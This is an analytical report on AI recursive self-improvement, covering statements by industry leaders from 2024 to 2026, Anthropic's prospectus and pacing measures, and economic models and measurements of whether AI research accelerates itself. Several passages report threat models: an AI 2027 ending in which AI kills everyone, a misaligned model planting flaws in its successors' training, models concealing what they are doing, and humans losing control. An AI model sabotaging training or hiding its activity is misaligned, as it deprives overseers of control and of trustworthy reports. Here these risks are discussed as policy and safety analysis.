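Amodei took a more moderate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He thought powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he rejected the idea that intelligence building on itself would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments take time, some data does not exist, and people and laws slow change. His essay is closer to the economists' argument about weak links than to *Situational Awareness*.

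### Superintelligence as a public goal, 2025

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to turn to superintelligence. Over the rest of the year, company leaders went from discussing AI self-improvement as a future danger to reporting that it had begun.

People outside the AI companies set out the fast version of events first. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human thinking speed, but research speeds up only 50-fold because computing power for experiments is limited. In one ending the AI kills everyone, while in the other the company slows down in time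 to keep control and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Vice-President J. D. Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. One version of its forecasting model assumed that the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that this assumption produces an early date almost regardless of how capable the first systems are. Kokotajlo's group accepted some of the criticism and later built a new model.

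Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) opened by announcing that "the takeoff has started". His evidence was modest. He said that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI as before, and that AI was helping OpenAI to do AI research faster. He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described other loops, in which economic value pays for more data centres and robots build more robots. Altman expected people to adapt to each change as it came, whereas in 2015 he had treated a similar process as possibly the greatest threat to human survival.

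On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was now in sight. The letter contained no data. Meta reported its quarterly results the same day and told investors it would spend at least $66 billion that year, mostly on data centres and other equipment, so shareholders were an important part of the letter's audience. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. In November he announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

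In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said the company aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail" at this, but that the public should know about the goal. On the same day, OpenAI completed the restructuring that made it easier to raise money, and Altman said it had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing.

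The first date has now passed. By September 2026, according to GovAI, OpenAI was reporting that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days. Pachocki had described the intern as a system that could meaningfully speed up the company's researchers, and by that description OpenAI appears to have met its goal. But the description was loose enough that a failure would have been hard to prove. Meeting the first goal on time is also only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, because the researcher planned for 2028 would have to choose its own problems, while a good intern works on problems chosen by someone else.

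A week after the livestream, OpenAI also warned that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In another post in December, it called such self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers did not share what they learned about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

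### Start-ups that sell the loop

By early 2026 investors could fund companies that aimed to create the feedback loop. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led work at Google on using AI to lay out computer chips, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. Better chips would train better AI, which would design better chips. The company raised $35 million in its first round and $300 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion. Recursive Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher and others, wanted to automate AI research. The Financial Times reported in April that the company had raised at least $500 million, also at a valuation of about $4 billion.

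These large sums for companies only months old were part of a wider trend. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest very large first funding rounds had gone to start-ups focused on self-improvement. An investor does not have to think an intelligence explosion is likely to pay such prices. If success would create a company worth $4 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it justifies a valuation of $4 billion. Good had reasoned in the same way about the value of an ultraintelligent machine.

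### "When AI builds itself"

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis discussed the loop on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei expected that AI systems good at coding and AI research would soon produce the next generation of models faster. Hassabis was less sure that the loop could close without people. He thought this more likely in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers, than in natural science, where somebody has to run an experiment. He also said he would favour a slower pace if everyone else agreed to it.

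In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a probability of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. A person could then tell a system to "make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do so, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*. The forecast covers only the automation of training, not how much better each successor would be.

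Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro made the full case in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. They wrote in the introduction that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

Favaro and Clark divided the work of building a model into engineering and research, and argued that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could now do much of both once a person had set the goal. For example, it wrote most of the company's new code. It was still much worse than people at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

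Favaro and Clark addressed the possible objection that these choices are the part of research that matters. They argued that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Most of this work, they said, can be automated. They also suspected that research judgement might be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

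Favaro and Clark claimed that their evidence implied "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. This goes further than the argument supports. If AI takes over everything except direction, research speeds up once, and it keeps getting faster only if each new model lets people direct more work than the last one did. The work that people still do also limits the total gain. Favaro and Clark acknowledged this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, and reported that Anthropic had already run into it because Claude was producing code faster than people could review it.

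They described three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, because judgement does not improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. They thought this unlikely, since improvement had not yet slowed in any of the abilities they measured. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the direction and check the results. They believed the evidence pointed to this one. The third was full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods would set the pace. They were least certain how this would affect safety. Small flaws in today's models might compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

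In their essay, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, as Scientific American accurately reported. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They wrote that a coordinated pause would be difficult because several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Somebody would also have to decide what should start and end a pause. They thought that one company could stop on its own immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, mainly changing which company led.

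The essay appeared three days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share sale. The Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". An analyst in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the result "marketing gold". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, also saw some marketing in it, but "a lot of very sincere beliefs" as well. In August, TIME's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) presented the automation of AI research as a race between companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

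### A joint warning in September

Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI, from rival companies, co-wrote a paper that GovAI published on 28 September 2026. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are listed first among its many authors. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks; the economist Anton Korinek; and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009.

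They claimed only that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that "preliminary evidence" suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They attributed the forecast of full automation within a few years to "some experts". They were addressing policymakers, including heads of government, and most of their recommendations would make sense even if the chance of an explosion were fairly small.

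They first want governments to have auditors inside the leading companies and to require those companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and whether AI systems take part in important research decisions. To control the pace, they propose that governments limit how fast capabilities can grow, monitor risky experiments and be able to shut them down, and agree internationally to slow down if necessary. They also want emergency plans for major cyberattacks, mass job losses or a loss of control over AI.

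The authors want AI research to take place in secure environments, such as networks cut off from the internet, which is close to what Altman suggested in 2015. The speed limit resembles OpenAI's proposal of May 2023. But the research is now under way, and Pachocki, one of the authors, is responsible for OpenAI's plan to automate it by March 2028. His signature therefore does not mean that OpenAI will slow down, though it does make it harder for the company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger or that reporting requirements were unreasonable.

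### From the IMF to the stock market

Clark gave his lecture in Bangkok less than three weeks later, to an audience of economists, bankers and officials. Although he had announced that the singularity had begun, he spent most of the lecture on the benefits of faster science. He began by noting that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. He argued that AI might reverse this decline because it can now do part of the research. His examples from 2026 included AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

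Clark's examples show that AI can contribute to discoveries in several fields, but not that those discoveries improve the next AI system, as Good's argument requires. On that point he was more cautious, saying that AI "is contributing to its own development". He also told his newsletter's readers that he was both narrating events in AI and helping to cause them. The IMF managing director's growth forecast implies something much smaller than a singularity.

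Anthropic presented the argument to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, which listed its own models' role in research as a source of risk. According to the passages Nolan quotes, this research includes work on safety, and a model with the wrong aims could introduce flaws "into the training of future models". Anthropic added that it might become less able to measure such problems because its models had become better at concealing what they were doing. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes a further warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

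A company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over risks it disclosed. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks is likely. Its description of its business is more informative. If Mowshowitz is right that the core of the plan is AI that builds better AI, Anthropic describes the same process in one document as both a danger to humanity and its main hope of success. Mowshowitz also complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

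A week later Anthropic amended the filing. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company warned that it might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy at which AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. It based this warning on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models. It said that no existing model had reached the threshold, but that it was still assessing the data. It also admitted that it had previously noticed large accelerations in its research only after they had happened.

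That admission counts against confident claims on either side, because a company that could miss a large acceleration could presumably also mistakenly believe one was happening. The warning is less dramatic than it may sound, because the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at roughly twice the earlier pace of progress, far short of an explosion in the strict sense. Anthropic also told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design leading models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if this became technically possible, and that it was considering a policy change to guarantee human control.

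The risks described in Anthropic's filing did not deter investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began on 19 November. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called the offering the largest initial share sale in history. One expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said that "this is not an ordinary technology risk", but financial commentary was often about more familiar matters. The headings of the five main points in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) concern cash, growth, shareholder control and the end of the boom in AI coding, and none mentions self-improvement. News reports of the amended filing, such as those collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), gave revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, about 13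 times as much as a year before. Growth like that could justify a high share price without an intelligence explosion, so the price does not show that investors believed in one.

Outside shareholders had little power over the matter. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's filing, a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

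On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei used some of that freedom when he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and the delay was a small exception. The *AI 2027* forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is consistent with the claim in the June essay that a pause by one company accomplishes little.

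Amodei also announced a measure that affects the feedback loop more directly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. If a new model appears every three months, the wait lengthens each round by about 15%. It would matter much more in a real explosion, where rounds would keep getting shorter, because no round could take less than two weeks. Ability could not become infinite in finite time under this rule, but it could still grow extremely fast. The rule also applies only to Anthropic, and only for as long as the company chooses to keep it.

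## Does AI research speed itself up enough?

Most sceptics now accept that AI helps with AI research, so the dispute has narrowed to how much it helps. Better systems speed up research, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Without more people or chips, AI progress can accelerate only if the speedup from better systems is greater than the slowdown from growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most useful framework for checking whether AI research speeds itself up enough, splitting the feedback into parts that AI companies could measure. In September 2026, they roughly estimated that the feedback was a little over half as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration requires, and was getting stronger.

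### Two paths from better algorithms to more discoveries

The framework starts from algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers need only a third as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency affects the rate of further discoveries in two ways. Directly, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Indirectly, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. The economists call this indirect effect the core feedback loop.

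The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$a + b \times c > 1$$

Here *a* is the direct effect of 1% more efficiency on the rate of discovery, *b* is the effect of 1% more efficiency on model capability, and *c* is the effect of 1% more capability on the rate of discovery. The whole left side is the power in the standard growth equation.

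Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.9, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% longer than the one before. If *c* rises to 1.2 because models have become better at research, the total is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time.

Progress could accelerate by itself while people still do part of the research, provided that its pace responds strongly enough to better models. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise quickly enough to prevent it.

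The condition might also hold for a year or two and then fail if human judgement, chips or good training data become the bottleneck.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues quantified the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They found that each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

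The 15% depends on two estimates. The first is the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. A 2024 study of the main stage of training found that efficiency tripled each year. Companies' staff and their computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

The second estimate is how much better algorithms raise the index. Among past models, those trained with three times as much computing scored about 7 points higher. The economists assumed that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as tripling the computing.

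If efficiency triples, models gain about 7 points. Tripling it again takes three times the research effort, and the 7-point gain has to supply that increase. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by roughly 15% (ln 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.15).

No company publishes the actual gain per point, so the economists inferred it from a survey. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model released with Claude Code, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

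The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, Claude Mythos Preview, which the staff were asked about, and Opus 4.8.

But the average could understate the recent gain per point. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. The economists think the gain per point has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

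The threshold is just as uncertain. In a 2026 estimate that covers all stages of training, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7% and reverses the conclusion. On the other hand, research effort may also be growing faster than the rate used in the calculation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

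The economists also note that outsiders' estimates of the computing used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If those estimates are too high, algorithms have probably improved faster than the calculation assumes, so the real threshold would be below 15%, and if they are too low, it would be higher.

Even the pessimistic version of this calculation puts the loop much closer to sustaining itself than Naam's estimate, which gives it a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength. The two calculations use different models and data, and neither is precise enough to rule out the other.

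### What research on software has returned

Several groups have directly estimated the return to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a return above 1 would make progress keep accelerating on its own.

Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, which has unusually long records. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several areas of software in Forethought's 2025 paper on automated AI research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden published further estimates the same year, as did Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collected the results.

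| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and these returns are far higher than those in the economy as a whole. This is the best statistical evidence for a software-driven intelligence explosion. However, most of the ranges include values below 1, and in all the studies, researchers' computing power was growing quickly while they improved the algorithms. If some of the improvements came from running more and larger experiments, adding researchers alone would achieve less than these figures suggest.

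Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, raises a different objection. The usual models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one. To avoid this assumption, Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

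An explosion then requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers has to cover a growing number of tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency gains cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. These estimates imply a return to research effort of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

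To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. These figures give a return of 3.45.

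Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest.

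A small change in assumptions would move the central estimate below the threshold. The efficiency return would be 0.84 if research inputs tripled each year, as in the calculation that gave 15%, instead of growing 2.4-fold.

The two papers seem to locate the weakness in different places, but both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that better models yet help research enough, whereas Tadepalli finds capability growing comfortably fast. Tadepalli's condition, however, describes the process after AI has taken over nearly every task, if present trends continue. The loop could therefore be too weak today and strong enough later.

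### Whether chips for experiments are the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for their experiments. The omission matters because testing a new idea for training models usually requires training a model. By one estimate, only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

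In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They compared what companies spent on each as the relative prices changed. If a company responds to cheaper chips by buying many more of them and hiring fewer people, the two are good substitutes. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. In the September framework, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call these findings inconclusive.

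Whether AI research speeds itself up enough depends much on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips allows more experiments as algorithms improve. But if each test has to use, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, a company that triples both its chips and its largest run can perform no more experiments than before.

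There is some evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore help only when companies also buy more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix, where capability on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops rising, however good the algorithms become.

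They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as many academics already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with AI researchers at a leading company.

In August 2026, security restrictions cut the computing that OpenAI's researchers could use for experiments on its Astra models by 59% in one week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if computing is scarce. OpenAI thinks that computing may limit research more as other obstacles disappear.

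### What the companies have measured

AI companies publish much larger numbers than the ones in these models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic researchers' estimate of their own output with AI | 4 times what it would be without AI |
| Speeding up a small training program at Anthropic | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
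| Time OpenAI's research agents work for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. But a post on the Redwood Research blog argued that even a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

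In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company gained the value of the fixes, not four years of an engineer's time. That value was presumably less than four years' salary. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog argued more generally that we learn little from the share of work done by AI, because having AI changes which work a company does.

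Surveys have similar problems. In one by METR (2026), technical workers typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave some of the lowest estimates. An earlier METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

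The speed-up test is more impressive, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast. It is good evidence that Claude now does better than people at this kind of task. But the result depends on how much the original program could be improved, and Anthropic does not claim that its real training runs became 52 times as fast.

The results of another Anthropic test depended on which examples it used. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

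OpenAI also qualifies its figures. By August 2026, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began tracking this in January 2025, but they also had many more chips. When its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their work.

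### An outside measurement of the pace

The best evidence about the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

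*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

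A doubling of the overall pace is a large effect, though only half of what Anthropic's researchers reported for their own output. The estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to a factor of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers started training models to reason at length before answering. A new method can therefore produce an acceleration of this size, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

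Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the feedback might not sustain itself. Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research considerably while a company keeps adding people and money.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

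### Narrow progress and growth spurts

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities of this kind, while most paid work requires broader ones. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, a company's models might therefore improve faster and faster at coding and mathematics but at the old pace at running a business or treating patients.

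In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents did better than two human researchers on a narrow problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

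Narrow ability might not be enough to keep even AI research accelerating. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces that process's computing to almost nothing, training uses about half as much computing and overall efficiency roughly doubles. Further gains then depend on somebody improving the other process, so progress speeds up temporarily instead of producing an intelligence explosion.

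METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 when people did the work, but people could keep making progress for longer. The agents apparently used up the easy improvements and could not find the hard ones. A more capable model might find more of them, so the result is better evidence about the value of running today's agents for longer than about the value of building better ones.

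### What happens if the loop is strong enough

Passing the test for self-sustaining acceleration would not show how extreme the result would be. Ord gives an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. It passes the test at every level of ability, though by a margin that shrinks as ability grows.

Economists might regard such a case as too special to matter, because the standard equation doesn't allow for it. Ord replies that this results from choosing that equation. Infinitely many other equations produce growth between the two, and nobody knows which kind describes AI research.

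Ability also cannot become infinite while each new model takes a fixed time to build. Suppose a company needs at least a month to train and test each model, and every model is twice as able as the last. Ability then rises at most about 4,000-fold in a year, which is very fast but still exponential growth.

Ord regards models based on efficiency as a lower bound in one respect, because AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent, not just more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar gap. Tadepalli's model counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient AI, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman choices about what to study. These omissions could lead the models to underestimate how much AI research would speed itself up, while leaving out chips for experiments could lead them to overestimate it.

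### The data and experiments that would settle more of it

The most valuable missing number is how quickly efficiency is improving in the leading AI models. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. AI companies could supply much of the missing information by publishing how much computing they have used to train each AI model since 2024.

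Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running these systems. That share of the budget would indicate how much companies think the systems contribute, since a company that spends sensibly puts more money where it gets more progress.

To find out whether chips are the bottleneck, a company could randomly assign different amounts of staff and computing to its research teams. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, researchers and chips are poor substitutes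 for each other.

A company could test the 15% threshold by randomly giving some researchers an older model and others a newer one. The effect of a one-point difference on the index would be hard to detect. But if the models were 8 points apart, the threshold implies that research output should roughly triple, which would be hard to miss. The test would have to last long enough to count useful discoveries, not only finished tasks.

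A list of what AI researchers do would make these results easier to interpret. Epoch AI has published a first version to help people see which parts of the job a test covers when scores on it rise. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's model research into 378 types of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only overall shares.

Better data might not produce agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same evidence differently. For example, if coding were rapidly automated, those who expect acceleration could take it as a sign that the rest of the work will follow, while those who expect a plateau could say that coding was the easy part.

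Much of the existing evidence is also secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. Companies withhold such data because the same details that show how AI speeds up research could also help a competitor speed up its own.

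## Would a jump in AI ability show up in the economy?

AI companies keep much of the evidence about their research secret, but the American government publishes figures on economic output every quarter. If rapid AI progress leads to explosive growth, those figures will eventually show it. Until then, the evidence is what forecasters expect, how investors price government bonds, and a few years of statistics from an economy that has only begun to use AI.

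### Forecasts that assume rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

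Respondents predicted the average annual growth of American output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both overall and assuming each of three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. At the slow level, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the moderate level, it can do almost all of those that take five days. At the rapid level, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The levels describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

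| Group | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2045–2049 are the most informative, because by then companies would have had 15 years to use the rapid level of AI. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%. At that rate an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The median for AI company staff and policy researchers was noticeably higher but still far below 30%. Karger and colleagues mostly combine these two groups, so the figures do not separate out what company staff expect.

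Economists gave the rapid level a 14% chance and the moderate level 47%, so few assumed that AI would stall. Tom Cunningham, who later co-wrote the framework for measuring feedback in AI research, had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes was about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

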